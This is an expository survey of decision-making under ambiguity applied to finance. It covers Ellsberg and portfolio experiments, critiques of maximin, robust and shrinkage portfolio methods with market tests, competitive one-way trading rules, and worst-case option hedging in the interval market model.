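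Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity*, use this rule for an investor who knows a share's volatility but not its average return, and who learns about the return from prices as she trades. They rewrite her problem as a worst case over priors, so that she behaves like an ordinary investor whose beliefs give extra weight to bad states. Their main application is a fund manager whose pay, like an option, rises with gains but does not fall with losses, which encourages gambling. They find that ambiguity aversion makes such a manager hold less of the risky asset, and that this effect is weaker where the pay does not reward risk.

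### An experiment with portfolios

Ellsberg's subjects had to choose between one bet and another, whereas an investor can reduce her exposure a little at a time. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, studied this kind of gradual choice with 154 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley. Each subject solved 50 problems, and the experimenters paid out on one of them, chosen at random. In every problem the subject divided a budget among three securities, whose prices changed from one problem to the next. Each security paid out in only one of three states. One state had a known chance of one in three, and the other two had unknown chances that added up to two in three.

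A subject could avoid all ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two ambiguous securities. A strict maxmin investor who considers every split of the unknown chances possible would do this at any prices. An alpha-maxmin investor who puts a weight of 0.4 on the best prior would do so as long as neither security cost more than 1.5 times as much as the other. An investor who follows the smooth rule should almost never buy exactly equal amounts.

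Ahn and colleagues excluded portfolios that were free of risk or that ignored it. Of the rest, 32.4% split the two ambiguous securities roughly equally, with neither above 55%. The figures were 26.4% and 28.2% for the pairs that included the security with known odds. The difference suggests some ambiguity aversion, but subjects evidently had other reasons to buy equal amounts too.

Ahn and colleagues then estimated each person's preferences, allowing for pessimism, a tendency to overweight bad outcomes even when the odds are known. They could classify all but six people.

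| | Ambiguity seeking | Ambiguity neutral | Ambiguity averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 99 | 10 |
| Pessimistic | 2 | 10 | 4 |

The 99 people in the middle, 64% of the total, made choices consistent with a single probability distribution. Only 16 people, about 10%, were clearly averse to ambiguity. That is a much smaller share than the half of US respondents whom Dimmock and colleagues counted as averse, and Ahn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only about 20% of subjects behaved as if neutral. The difference partly reflects the test. Ahn and colleagues counted a person as averse only if the effect was statistically significant in 50 noisy choices, so mild aversion could easily go unnoticed. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most people invest by maximin.

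### Sims and the least favourable prior

Even if few people use maximin, it could still be good advice. In 2001 the economist Sims argued in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* that it is not. He was writing about central banks, to which several economists had begun to apply the theory.

His main objection is that maximin violates Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a result that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg's subjects violate it by letting yellow affect their choices, even though yellow pays the same on both bets in each pair. Sims warns that a person who applies maximin afresh to each decision can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

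For example, a trader who owns one of each of the two opposite shares is sure to end with 220. If someone offers her 95 for the first share and she considers that share alone, she sells, because its worst value is 90. She sells the second for 95 on the same reasoning and now has 190, which is 30 less than she was sure to get by keeping both. She would have refused if she had judged each offer together with everything else she owned, but this requires more care than the simple rule seems to.

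Sims does accept maximin as a shortcut. It produces a prior, and the decision-maker can ask whether she finds that prior believable. The statistician I. J. Good had similarly suggested in 1952 that a minimax solution is reasonable only if the least favourable distribution is reasonable. By this test, the trader should doubt her answer for security 1, because she expects the price to rise and the worst prior gives it no chance of rising above 100.

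He also complains that economists who use maximin ignore major uncertainties while studying minor ones. Their models of monetary policy allowed for errors in the coefficients of equations, but assumed that interest rates could always fall further and that output above its inflation-free level was as undesirable as output below it. He fears that the word "robustness" will mislead people into thinking they have accounted for the important uncertainties.

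Belenky and Egorova's game has the same weakness. The trader gives nature a range for every price but treats her success rate of 60% as exact, although her test of 153 forecasts is consistent with rates between 52% and 68%. If nature could also choose the success rate from this range, it would choose 52%, and the guarantee for 150 shares would fall from 13,500 to 13,200 dollars. The set of priors would still be convex, and she could still use linear programming.

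Sims criticised the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, among others. Asked about the criticism in *An Interview with Thomas J. Sargent* (Evans and Honkapohja, 2005), Sargent answered that Sims thinks it unwise to leave Savage's framework of a single model, partly because staying inside it makes analysis easier. Sargent himself complained that everyone in standard macroeconomic models, including the economist, shares one model, and he and Hansen wanted to describe people who distrust their models.

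Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, also explain how to limit that distrust. They compare the reference model with nature's worst model and calculate how often a statistician with the available data would confuse the two. If she would rarely confuse them, the worst model is too far from the evidence to worry about.

The investor who put 55% of her money into the single share was guarding against a one in four chance of a rise, although her reference chance was one in two. Someone who picks the likelier of these two models is wrong about 12% of the time after 20 periods of data and about 2% of the time after 60. An investor with 60 periods of data therefore has little reason to fear a chance as low as one in four, and could raise *β* and buy more.

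This is a good way to decide how large the set should be, but it does not address Sims's point about which doubts to include. A set can be the right size and still leave out the possibility that matters most. Hansen and Sargent have kept working on the theory, and *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* brings robust control, a method engineers use for controlling systems they do not fully understand, into statistical decision theory.

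### Is it rational to avoid ambiguity?

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that we should not treat Ellsberg's choices as rational. They say that treating them as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as refusing free information or letting sunk costs affect a decision.

Ellsberg's urn can illustrate why someone might refuse information. Suppose a person thinks that any number of the 60 balls could be black. She prefers "black or yellow", which is worth $67 to her, to "red or yellow", which is worth $33 at worst. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, she updates each of her priors, and "black or yellow" is then worth nothing at worst, while "red or yellow" is worth $33. She would therefore choose "red or yellow". She can foresee this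 and considers it the worse plan in advance, so she would pay up to $33 not to be told.

She could avoid the problem by sticking to her original choice. But then the bets' payoffs on yellow would still influence her after she learned that the ball is not yellow, which is like letting a sunk cost affect a decision. In Belenky and Egorova's game, the trader learns nothing between buying and the payoff, so the difficulty arises only when she trades repeatedly.

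Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute Ellsberg's results to misplaced suspicion. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet on an urn of unknown contents may have filled it to win, so it makes sense to be suspicious, and people carry this habit into experiments where nobody has rigged anything. The explanation fits a stock market less well. A small trader's choices do not affect prices, but the person selling her a share may know more about the company than she does, so some suspicion is reasonable.

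*Economics and Philosophy* published their article in a 2009 special issue with several replies. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agreed that the theory fails to make Ellsberg's choices rational. He thought that a rational person facing ambiguity should look for choices that hold up well under many distributions, without trying to avoid ambiguity for its own sake. That person's ranking of two options may then depend on what else is available, which Nehring considers legitimate. The same dependence arose when the broker's offer changed the choice under Savage's regret rule.

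In *Is it Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler replied that the axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another. When she has too little information to justify any particular prior, they think it more rational to admit this than to pretend to have one. For example, if the trader treated every price in a range as equally likely, her choices would be consistent, but that would not give her a reason to believe the prices were equally likely.

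Other defenders thought the debate had focused too much on urn examples, which are not the best way to show why sensible people might take ambiguity into account. They added that the theory can help explain behavior even if its critics are right about rationality. Dow and Werlang's no-trade interval is one such explanation.

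## Comparison with portfolios built on an estimated distribution

An investor who accepts a single distribution does not need to treat nature as an opponent, because she can calculate the average result of every portfolio and buy the best one. Belenky and Egorova take this approach in the first of their two models, which applies Laplace's rule to a continuous range of prices by treating them all as equally likely.

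### The same trader without nature

Security 1 ends at 107.50 dollars on average after a rise and at 87.50 after a fall, and the model splits the 0.4 chance of a wrong forecast equally between a fall and no change. This gives the average prices mentioned earlier, 102 dollars for security 1 and 45.875 for security 2, compared with 100 and 50 today. The trader gains an average of 2 dollars on each share of security 1 she buys and 4.125 dollars on each share of security 2 she sells short. Unlike the game, this model includes her cash and the return of the borrowed shares at *t* + 1, so these figures are real changes in her wealth.

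The trader's credit limit allows purchases and short sales worth 15,000 dollars in total. On average, each dollar of security 2 sold short gains 8.25 cents and each dollar of security 1 bought gains 2 cents, so without any other limit she would sell 300 shares of security 2 short and buy nothing. If she can borrow only 100 shares, as in the game, she sells 100 shares of security 2 short and buys 100 shares of security 1, for an average gain of 612.50 dollars.

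| Plan | Average gain if prices are uniform | Weighted worst case | Outright worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 100 of security 1, short 100 of security 2 | +612.50 | −1,450 | −4,000 |
| Short 100 of security 2 only | +412.50 | −450 | −1,500 |
| Buy 150 of security 1, short 100 of security 2 (the game's answer) | +712.50 | −1,950 | −5,250 |
| Keep the cash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maximin trader who measures her results in cash stays out of the market, for the reasons given earlier. The two traders agree about the forecasts and price ranges but disagree about where in each range the price will end up. This difference alone turns an average gain of 612.50 into an average loss of 1,450.

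The uniform distribution gives weak support for buying security 1. A traded share almost never ends a month at exactly the price where it began, so suppose she assigns the whole probability of 0.4 to a fall. The average price is then 0.6 × 107.50 + 0.4 × 87.50 = 99.50, and she should not buy. If she ignored her forecast and treated every price from 75 to 115 as equally likely, the average would be 95, and she should sell security 1 short. Laplace's rule gives three different answers because it depends on how she lists the cases, and so violates Milnor's column duplication axiom. The case for selling security 2 short is stronger, because the sale still gains 3 dollars a share on average if she assigns the whole probability of 0.3 to a rise.

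Belenky and Egorova add a safety condition under which the trader acts only if her average wealth at *t* + 1 is at least some multiple of her present wealth. Here the average is 10,612.50 dollars, so she trades if the multiple is 1.06 or lower. The condition rules out unattractive trades, but because it concerns only the average, it does not protect her against a bad outcome, such as ending with 6,000 dollars.

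A trader may trust a distribution for some securities and only a range for others. Belenky and Egorova suggest that she divide her money between the two groups in advance and use one model for each. At least if she can buy fractions of a share, one linear programme can instead cover both groups under a shared budget, because the average gains on the first group are linear in her purchases and so fit into the term ⟨*c*, *x*⟩ of Belen'kii's 1980 problem. This contradicts Belenky and Egorova's view that a shared budget would need a completely different kind of model.

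### Errors in the estimated averages

Neither of these models takes account of how widely results scatter. Belenky and Egorova left risk out because including it would lead to large nonlinear programmes with whole-number variables. If the two prices move independently, as they assume, the gain of 612.50 has a standard deviation of about 1,140 dollars. Mean-variance theory charges the trader for this. She maximises

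⟨*x*, *m*⟩ − (*g*/2) × ⟨*x*, *Cx*⟩,

where *x* lists the fractions of her wealth in each asset, *m* the average returns in excess of cash, *C* is the covariance matrix and *g* measures how much she dislikes risk. For a single asset with standard deviation *σ*, the best fraction is *m*/(*gσ*²). With a *g* of 10, our trader would buy about 24 shares of security 1 and sell about 88 of security 2 short. Her average gain would fall to 411 dollars and its standard deviation to 640.

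Investors usually estimate *m* and *C* from past returns. Suppose a share index has earned 8 percentage points a year more than cash over 25 years, with a standard deviation of 20%. An investor with a *g* of 4 puts 0.08/(4 × 0.04) = 50% of her money into it. The standard error of the average is 20/√25 = 4 points, so the true figure could easily be anything from 0 to 16. Daily or hourly data would not help, because average growth over the period depends only on the first and last prices. The variance is much easier to estimate, since 300 monthly returns give it to within about 8%. A typical error in the average therefore changes her holding by half, compared with about a twelfth for a typical error in the variance.

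Kellerer's *Portfolio Optimization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2019) reviews research on how estimation errors affect portfolios. Chopra and Ziemba (1993) concluded that investors should concentrate on estimating average returns, because errors in them do the most damage. Best and Grauer (1991) found that a small increase in one asset's average return can remove half of the assets from a portfolio while barely changing the portfolio's risk and return.

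This can happen with two similar shares. Both have a standard deviation of 20%, their correlation is 0.9, and their true average return is 8 points above cash. The best portfolio for a *g* of 4 has 26% in each. If the investor estimates 9 points for the first share and 8 for the second, she puts 59% into the first and sells 3% of the second short. Even with 25 years of data, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.8 points, so an error of 1 point is common. The mistake costs her only about as much as a fee of 0.17% a year, because the shares are near substitutes.

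The cost grows with the number of assets. Michaud (1989) described mean-variance optimisation as "error maximization", because the investor buys most of the assets whose returns she has overestimated. One can calculate the average damage if *C* is known. Let *S* be the highest Sharpe ratio that any mix of the assets offers, where the Sharpe ratio is the average return in excess of cash divided by the standard deviation. With *N* assets and *T* years of data, the investor's average result, on the scale she is maximising, is

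(*S*² − *N*/*T*)/(2*g*).

Each extra asset adds 1/*T* to the loss from estimation error. If *S* is 0.4 and *T* is 25, one asset gives 0.16 − 0.04, so error removes a quarter of the trader's benefit. Ten assets give 0.16 − 0.40, which is negative, so she would have done better to stay in cash.

The same formula shows why a portfolio of equal amounts, which needs no estimates, is hard to beat. If such a portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.25, and the investor holds the right amount of it, mean-variance optimisation overtakes it only when *T* exceeds *N*/(0.4² − 0.25²), which is 256 years for 25 assets. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) used parameters that match the US stock market and calculated a similar figure of about 3,000 months of data for 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for 50. They also tested 14 optimising rules on seven sets of market data and found that none was consistently better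 than equal weights.

### How much a maximin investor keeps

An investor can respond to these errors by letting nature choose the averages. Suppose they lie in an ellipsoid of radius *e* around her estimates, with a shape given by *C*. As with the ellipsoids of returns described earlier, the worst average return of a portfolio is its estimated average minus *e* times its standard deviation *s*. A maximin investor who also dislikes risk therefore maximises

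⟨*x*, *m*⟩ − *es* − (*g*/2)*s*².

For any given *s*, she does best with the mix whose Sharpe ratio is highest. It earns *Ss*, and she adjusts *s* by holding more or less cash. Her problem reduces to choosing the *s* that maximises

(*S* − *e*)*s* − (*g*/2)*s*².

The answer is *s* = (*S* − *e*)/*g*, or zero if *e* is larger than *S*. An investor who trusted her estimates would choose *s* = *S*/*g*. So the maximin portfolio is the mean-variance portfolio multiplied by

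1 − *e*/*S*,

with the rest in cash.

For the share index, *S* is 0.4. A 95% confidence interval for the average return extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so *e* is 1.96/√25 = 0.392. She keeps 1 − 0.392/0.4 = 2% of her original position, which reduces her holding from 50% of her wealth to 1%.

The trader holds nothing when the ellipsoid includes the possibility that no asset earns more than cash on average. This is the earlier no-trade set, with nature choosing average returns instead of prices. With a 95% ellipsoid, she invests only if her data reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that all the assets earn the same as cash. Rejection gets harder as she adds assets, because the ellipsoid must cover errors in all the averages at once. With 25 years of data, its radius is 0.49 for two assets, 0.86 for ten and 1.23 for 25.

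Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007), in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*, developed this approach from the theory of multiple priors. Their investor can be more doubtful about some assets than others, such as foreign shares, and can also doubt the economic model she uses to predict returns. In their test on eight international share indices, the approach produced more stable weights and a higher out-of-sample Sharpe ratio than mean-variance and Bayesian portfolios.

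The result of such a test depends almost entirely on the size of the confidence region. With ten years of data on eight indices, a 95% ellipsoid has a radius of about 1.25, three times the Sharpe ratio of the share index above. An investor who insisted on that level of confidence would nearly always hold only cash.

### Robust optimisation as shrinkage

Bernd Scherer argued in 2007 that robust optimisation is equivalent to shrinkage, a statistical method that pulls noisy estimates towards a safe value, and that investors gain nothing by doing it in this indirect way. The scaling formula supports his argument when the investor can hold cash, because she would make the same choice if she multiplied every estimated average by 1 − *e*/*S* and then ignored the uncertainty.

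Scherer also complained that robust optimisation gives investors no good way to choose how much to shrink. This seems to be the more serious criticism. If the true Sharpe ratio is *S*, the multiple of the mean-variance portfolio that does best on average is

*S*²/(*S*² + *N*/*T*).

| Years of data on one asset | Fraction kept under a 95% interval | Fraction that does best on average |
|---|---|---|
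| 25 | 2% | 80% |
| 50 | 31% | 89% |
| 100 | 51% | 94% |
| 200 | 65% | 97% |

To keep 80% with 25 years of data, a maximin investor would need a radius of 0.08, which gives a confidence interval of only 31%. The comparison is a little unfair to her, because nobody knows *S* in advance. If the index really earned no more than cash, keeping 80% would expose her to risk for no extra return. But the comparison shows that a confidence level borrowed from scientific testing is a poor guide to how much to invest.

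Shrinking towards cash also leaves the mix of risky assets unchanged. The investor who put 59% into one share and −3% into a nearly identical share would hold smaller amounts of both in the same proportions. The ellipsoid improves the mix only when she can't hold cash. *Robust and Sparse Portfolio Selection* (2024) proves that the robust portfolio is then a weighted average of the mean-variance portfolio and the lowest-variance portfolio, and that it approaches the lowest-variance portfolio as the uncertainty grows. Garlappi and colleagues had proved a similar result for one special case in another version of *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*. For the two similar shares, the lowest-variance portfolio is an even split. An investor with no cash would put 81% into the first share if she trusted her estimates, and 69% if she used a 95% ellipsoid.

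Investors had simpler remedies for estimation error long before this. Banning short sales or capping each holding cannot improve a portfolio's estimated performance, because it removes options. Kellerer reports a simulation by Frost and Savarino (1988) in which such limits nevertheless improved actual performance. In the example of the two shares, a cap of 30% on each would give holdings of 30% and 23%, close to the ideal 26% and 26%. Rolf Banz objected that people use constraints "to force the results which one desires", and the same objection could be made to the choice of radius.

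Michaud's remedy was resampling, in which the investor simulates many alternative histories, optimises a portfolio for each and combines the results. Scherer criticised this because every simulated history starts from the same data and so contains the same error. In a comparison by Fletcher and Hillier (2001), neither resampled nor ordinary mean-variance portfolios outperformed the other.

### Tests on market data

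Kellerer repeated the test by Garlappi and colleagues on the eight indices, varied the length of the data, the investor's risk aversion and the period, and then ran it on the 30 German shares in the DAX index. The ambiguity-averse portfolio could do better than both the mean-variance portfolio and a Bayesian one, but in most of the tests it did worse than equal weights and the lowest-variance portfolio. Neither of those uses estimates of average returns, which suggests that the estimates did more harm than good, even after shrinkage. A maximin investor also ends up with equal weights under high ambiguity, as the last section showed for Wasserstein balls, so these results count against a particular choice of uncertainty set more than against maximin in general.

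*Deep Declarative Risk Budgeting Portfolios* (2025) summarises a comparison by Georgantas and colleagues (2024), in which robust portfolios generally did better than their ordinary counterparts. A robust portfolio using an ellipsoid of possible average returns beat the mean-variance portfolio on five of six indicators over the full period, but did less well in crises. One using a separate range for each average lagged in calm markets but was consistently better in crashes, so an investor would have had to predict market conditions to choose between them.

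*Robust MCVaR Portfolio Optimization with Ellipsoidal Support* (2025) tests a robust portfolio on six stock markets, including Japan's Nikkei 225, India's NIFTY 50 and Brazil's Bovespa, and compares it with the market index, an equally weighted portfolio and a version of the model that ignores uncertainty. The robust portfolio often had a higher average return and lower risk. But an investor has to choose the model's setting before seeing the results, and the best setting varied by market. Sometimes one setting gave the highest return and another the lowest risk.

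Using many performance measures creates a similar problem. *Robust enhanced index tracking portfolio selection under distributional uncertainty* (2026) compares its worst-case portfolios with mean-variance and equal-weighted ones on eight measures, including cumulative wealth, the Sharpe ratio and two related measures. With that many measures, a portfolio with no real advantage is still likely to come first on a few.

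Akkaya, Yayla and colleagues (2026) ran one of the longest recent tests in *Sparsity Regularized and Robust Mean Variance Portfolio Selection Under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty*. They used daily returns from July 2004 to June 2026 on 100 US portfolios, formed by sorting companies by size and by the ratio of book value to market value. At each date they estimated averages and covariances from the previous 252 trading days, chose a portfolio and held it for 21 days. Both the robust and the ordinary methods included a fixed penalty for each holding, to keep the number of holdings small.

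| Penalty per holding | Radius | Sharpe ratio, ordinary | Sharpe ratio, robust | Average holdings, ordinary | Average holdings, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

The robust investor did better in three of the four settings and equally well in the other. Akkaya and colleagues do not claim that this result holds in general.

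Part of the robust investor's advantage may have little to do with ambiguity. Investors in this model minimise variance subject to a target return, and the robust investor must reach the target even if the average returns are the worst in the ellipsoid. Her portfolio therefore needs a standard deviation of the target divided by *S* − *e*, compared with the target divided by *S* for the ordinary investor. If *e* is at least *S*, she cannot reach the target at all. Robustness thus makes her position larger, whereas it made the investor's position smaller in Garlappi and colleagues' model. A larger position has a larger variance, so the benefit of spreading it over several holdings more easily outweighs the fixed penalty for each one. The ordinary investor usually held only one of the 100 portfolios, and might have closed some of the gap with a smaller penalty.

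The test omits trading costs and an equal-weighted portfolio. It also covers only 215 holding periods, about 18 years, because Akkaya and colleagues skipped dates on which no asset had a high enough estimated Sharpe ratio. Over 18 years, a measured Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.24, larger than any difference in the table. Comparing two portfolios is more precise when their returns move together, but still not precise enough to detect differences this small. If the correlation is 0.9, it takes about 77 years of returns to establish a difference of 0.1 at the usual 95% level. No market test of this kind has that much data, which helps explain why researchers keep reaching different conclusions.

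### Ambiguity aversion or risk aversion

Under the scaling formula, if *S* is 0.4, an investor with a *g* of 4 and a radius of 0.2 holds half of her mean-variance portfolio. An investor with a *g* of 8 and no doubts about her estimates holds the same portfolio, so someone who saw only their holdings on one date could not tell which of them disliked ambiguity and which was more averse to risk.

An observer can tell the two investors apart if *S* changes. If share prices fall and *S*, the highest Sharpe ratio on offer, rises to 0.8, the doubtful investor keeps 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75% of what she would hold without doubts, while the risk-averse one still holds half as much as someone with a *g* of 4. If *S* drops below 0.2, only the doubtful investor sells everything. In practice the observer would also have to know what Sharpe ratio each investor had in mind.

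Bäuerle and MacKay (2026), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning*, build the distinction into the investor's aim. They use the fact that variance splits into two parts. If several models of the market are possible, final wealth varies within each model, and its average also varies from one model to another. The investor maximises

average wealth − *a* × (average variance within models) − *b* × (variance of the averages between models).

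When *a* equals *b*, this is ordinary mean-variance theory. When *b* is larger, the trader dislikes not knowing the right model more than she dislikes ordinary risk. She starts with probabilities for the models and revises them as prices move. Bäuerle and MacKay find the best trading strategy and show that, for one share and under a mild condition, ambiguity aversion always makes her hold less of it.

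In the main example, a share has a volatility of 20% a year and an average return of either 3% or 9%, with equal probability. An investor who starts with a wealth of 1 and trades for three months ends with 1.01 on average under most of the settings tested.

| *a* (risk) | *b* (ambiguity) | Variance of final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00563 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.00348 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.00129 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.00139 |

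The last two investors have very different attitudes but almost the same range of results. Bäuerle and MacKay conclude that the payoff is much more sensitive to risk aversion than to ambiguity aversion.

A simpler investor, who buys once and holds for the three months, shows where this comes from. For each unit of wealth she puts into the share, the variance within each model is 0.2² × 0.25 = 0.01. The two possible average gains are 0.75% and 2.25%, so the variance between models is 0.0075², or about 0.000056. Ambiguity contributes so little over three months that *b* has to be nearly 180 times as large as *a* to matter as much. The best fraction to invest is

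0.015 / (2 × (0.01*a* + 0.000056*b*)).

This is 35% for the investor with weights of 1 and 200 and 37% for the one with weights of 2 and 5. The holding depends only on the sum in the brackets, so a small rise in *a* can have the same effect as a much larger rise in *b*.

Under the full strategy with a *b* of 200, final wealth starts to fall if the share does exceptionally well, because the investor avoids a large holding even in a strong market. With moderate ambiguity aversion, final wealth keeps rising. But the share would rarely rise enough for an observer to tell the two apart.

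Suppose a second share has the same volatility as the first and its average return is known to be 6%. Its variance between models is then zero.

| Investor | Fraction in the share with a known average | Fraction in the share with an unknown average |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 200 | 75% | 35% |
| *a* = 2, *b* = 5 | 38% | 37% |

When the average return is unknown, the ambiguity-averse investor cuts her holding by more than half, while the risk-averse investor hardly changes hers. Ellsberg's urn and the three securities in Ahn and colleagues' experiment also let researchers compare choices under known and unknown odds. Brokerage records alone don't allow this comparison, because no real share has a known average return.

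## Trading against nature over many periods

Belenky and Egorova's trader looks only one step ahead, then solves a new game at the next step. She can therefore miss trades that take longer to become profitable. Suppose a share is certain to rise by at least 1 dollar a day for ten days, and her broker charges 3 dollars for each share she buys. In each one-day game she could lose 2 dollars by buying, so she never buys, although buying once and holding for ten days would earn at least 7 dollars. She also has no way to decide how long to wait for a better price.

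### Selling when only the price limits are known

Suppose the trader has 1,000 shares that she must sell by the end of the month. Each day she sees the price and decides how many to sell, and she cannot buy any back. She knows only that the price will stay between *m* = 100 and *M* = 200. Computer scientists call this problem one-way trading.

Maximin does not help her choose a plan here. Nature can keep the price at 100 every day, so every plan guarantees exactly 100 a share. In *Optimal Search and One-Way Trading Online Algorithms* (2001), El-Yaniv, Fiat, Karp and Turpin therefore judge a plan by the fraction of the month's highest price that it secures in the worst case. This resembles Savage's regret, but uses a ratio instead of a difference.

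A simple plan is to sell everything the first time the price reaches √(*mM*), which is about 141. If the price gets there, she receives at least 141, and the best price is at most 200. If it never does, she receives at least 100, and the best price is below 141. Either way, she gets at least about 71% of the best price.

She can do better by selling gradually. Under the threat-based rule, she prepares for the threat that the price will drop to *m* and stay there. Let 1/*c* be the fraction she wants to secure.

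1. She sells only when the price reaches a new high.
2. She then sells just enough that, if the price dropped to *m* for the rest of the month, her total would still be 1/*c* of that high.

For *M*/*m* = 2, the best possible *c* is 1.278, which guarantees her 78% of the highest price. If the price is 120 on the first day, she sells nothing, because 78% of 120 is about 94 and she is sure of 100. If it then rises to 140, she needs an average of 109.5 a share. Each share she sells at 140 instead of 100 adds 40 dollars, so she sells 238 of her 1,000 shares. At 130 the next day, she sells nothing. At 170, she needs an average of 133, so she sells another 335. If the price then falls to 100, she sells the last 427 and has about 132,970 dollars, or 78% of the 170,000 she could have had.

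The best *c* is the one at which she runs out of shares just as the price reaches *M*. When the high rises by a small amount d*p*, her floor has to rise by d*p*/*c*, and each share sold raises it by *p* − *m*. She therefore sells a fraction d*p*/(*c*(*p* − *m*)) of her holding. She starts at a price of *cm*, and adding up these fractions from there to *M* must give 1, so

*c* = ln[ (*M*/*m* − 1) / (*c* − 1) ].

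If the trader aimed for a higher fraction, nature could raise the price slowly until she had nothing left to sell. Nature has less room to do this when there are few trading days, and with only two the trader can guarantee 85%.

*Online Financial Algorithms Competitive Analysis* (2012) gives the values of *c* for several price ranges, and also for a trader who knows the ratio *M*/*m* but neither limit. In percentages of the best price, they are:

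| *M*/*m* | Threat-based, both limits known | Threat-based, only the ratio known | Sell everything at √(*mM*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 67% | 71% |
| 4 | 62% | 47% | 50% |
| 8 | 51% | 36% | 35% |
| 32 | 35% | 23% | 18% |

A trader who knows neither the price limits nor their ratio cannot guarantee herself any fixed fraction of the best price. The guarantee also depends on the price staying within the limits. In the example, if the price fell to 60 instead of 100 after reaching 170, she would end with 68% of the best price.

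Someone who must sell everything at once, such as the owner of a house, can get the same 78% on average by choosing her reservation price at random. She sets the probability that it lies below any given price equal to the fraction of shares the threat-based rule would have sold by the time the market reached that price, so her reservation price is below 153 half the time. This is the same correspondence between a mixed strategy and a portfolio, but spread over time instead of over shares.

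Buying is harder than selling. A buyer who must have the goods by the end of the month risks the price jumping to *M*. By the same reasoning, she can limit her cost to 1.30 times the lowest price when *M*/*m* is 2, but only to about 4.3 times when it is 32. For large ranges the multiple grows with the square root of *M*/*m*, whereas a seller's *c* grows only with its logarithm. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026) extends the problem to energy buyers who also pay a charge based on their peak purchase. With a price between *L* and *U*, a charge *C* and *T* periods, the best worst-case multiple is of the order of √(*U*/(*L* + *C*/*T*)). It is finite even if the price can fall to zero, because a buyer with perfect hindsight still pays at least *C*/*T*.

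Some recent trading rules also use a forecast without relying on it completely. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) tests such rules on five years of monthly sales of the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, against baselines that include El-Yaniv's rule. In the energy problem, rules that use the previous day's published prices as forecasts come within about 20% of the lowest possible cost on average.

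### Covering an option for certain

The seller in one-way trading cannot rule out a bad result in dollars, because nothing she trades offsets her shares, but someone who sells an option can offset it by trading the underlying share. Suppose the trader sells a call with a strike of 100 on a share that costs 100 today and will be worth between 80 and 125 tomorrow, and that interest is zero. She wants the smallest sum *X* that, together with a holding of γ shares, is certain to cover what she will owe.

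If the final price is 125, she owes 25 on the call and has gained 25 on each of her γ shares, so she needs *X* + 25γ ≥ 25. If it is 80, she owes nothing but has lost 20 on each share, so she needs *X* − 20γ ≥ 0. The smallest *X* that meets both conditions is 11.11, with γ = 5/9. She buys the 5/9 of a share with the 11.11 and a loan of 44.44. Her portfolio's value is linear in the final price and the debt on the call is convex, so a portfolio that covers the debt at 80 and 125 also covers it at every price in between. At a final price of 100, she owes nothing on the call and keeps the 11.11.

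Kolokoltsov (2011), in *Game theoretic analysis of incomplete markets*, treats such hedging as a zero-sum game between an investor and nature, and defines the hedge price as the least capital that meets the obligation however prices move within the rules. He assumes no probabilities, but solving the game produces them. The mixture worst for the investor puts probability 4/9 on a price of 125 and 5/9 on a price of 80, which makes the average price 100 and the average debt 11.11. These are the "risk-neutral" probabilities of standard option theory, under which a share earns no more on average than cash.

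Even if she hedges by selling shares short, the buyer of the call can be sure of not losing only if she pays nothing, because the share may end at exactly 100. At any price between 0 and 11.11, neither side can be certain of a profit. Kolokoltsov treats the width of this interval as a measure of the risk that trading cannot remove. If the share could only end at 80 or 125, the buyer's and seller's limits would both be 11.11 and the interval would disappear.

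Several groups had the idea of letting the price move anywhere in an interval, and Roorda, Engwerda and Schumacher named it the *interval model*. Seven of the main contributors, including Pierre Bernhard, collected their results in *The Interval Market Model in Mathematical Finance*.

### Working backwards from the last day

With more than one day to go, the trader starts from the end. Write *V*ₜ(*S*) for the money she needs on day *t* if the price is *S*. On the last day this is her debt, the larger of *S* − 100 and 0. For each earlier day,

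*V*ₜ₋₁(*S*) = min over γ of max over *S*′ of [ *V*ₜ(*S*′) − γ(*S*′ − *S*) ],

where *S*′ is any price nature may choose for the next day. The expression in brackets is what she will need tomorrow minus what her shares will have earned. Nature makes it as large as it can, and she chooses the holding that keeps the largest value lowest. This is the Bellman–Isaacs equation of the game.

Suppose the call expires in two days, and each day the price can move to anywhere between 0.8 and 1.25 times the previous day's price. If the price rises to 125 tomorrow, it cannot end below 100, so the call is certain to be exercised. One share and a debt of 100 dollars cover it exactly, and that position costs 25 dollars. If the price falls to 80 tomorrow, it cannot end above 100, so the trader needs nothing. These are the same amounts as in the one-day problem, so she again needs 11.11 dollars today. With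 three days to expiry, she needs 16.60 dollars. She adjusts her holding each day. Keeping the initial 0.556 of a share for both days of the two-day problem would leave her 13.89 dollars short if the price rose to 156.25.

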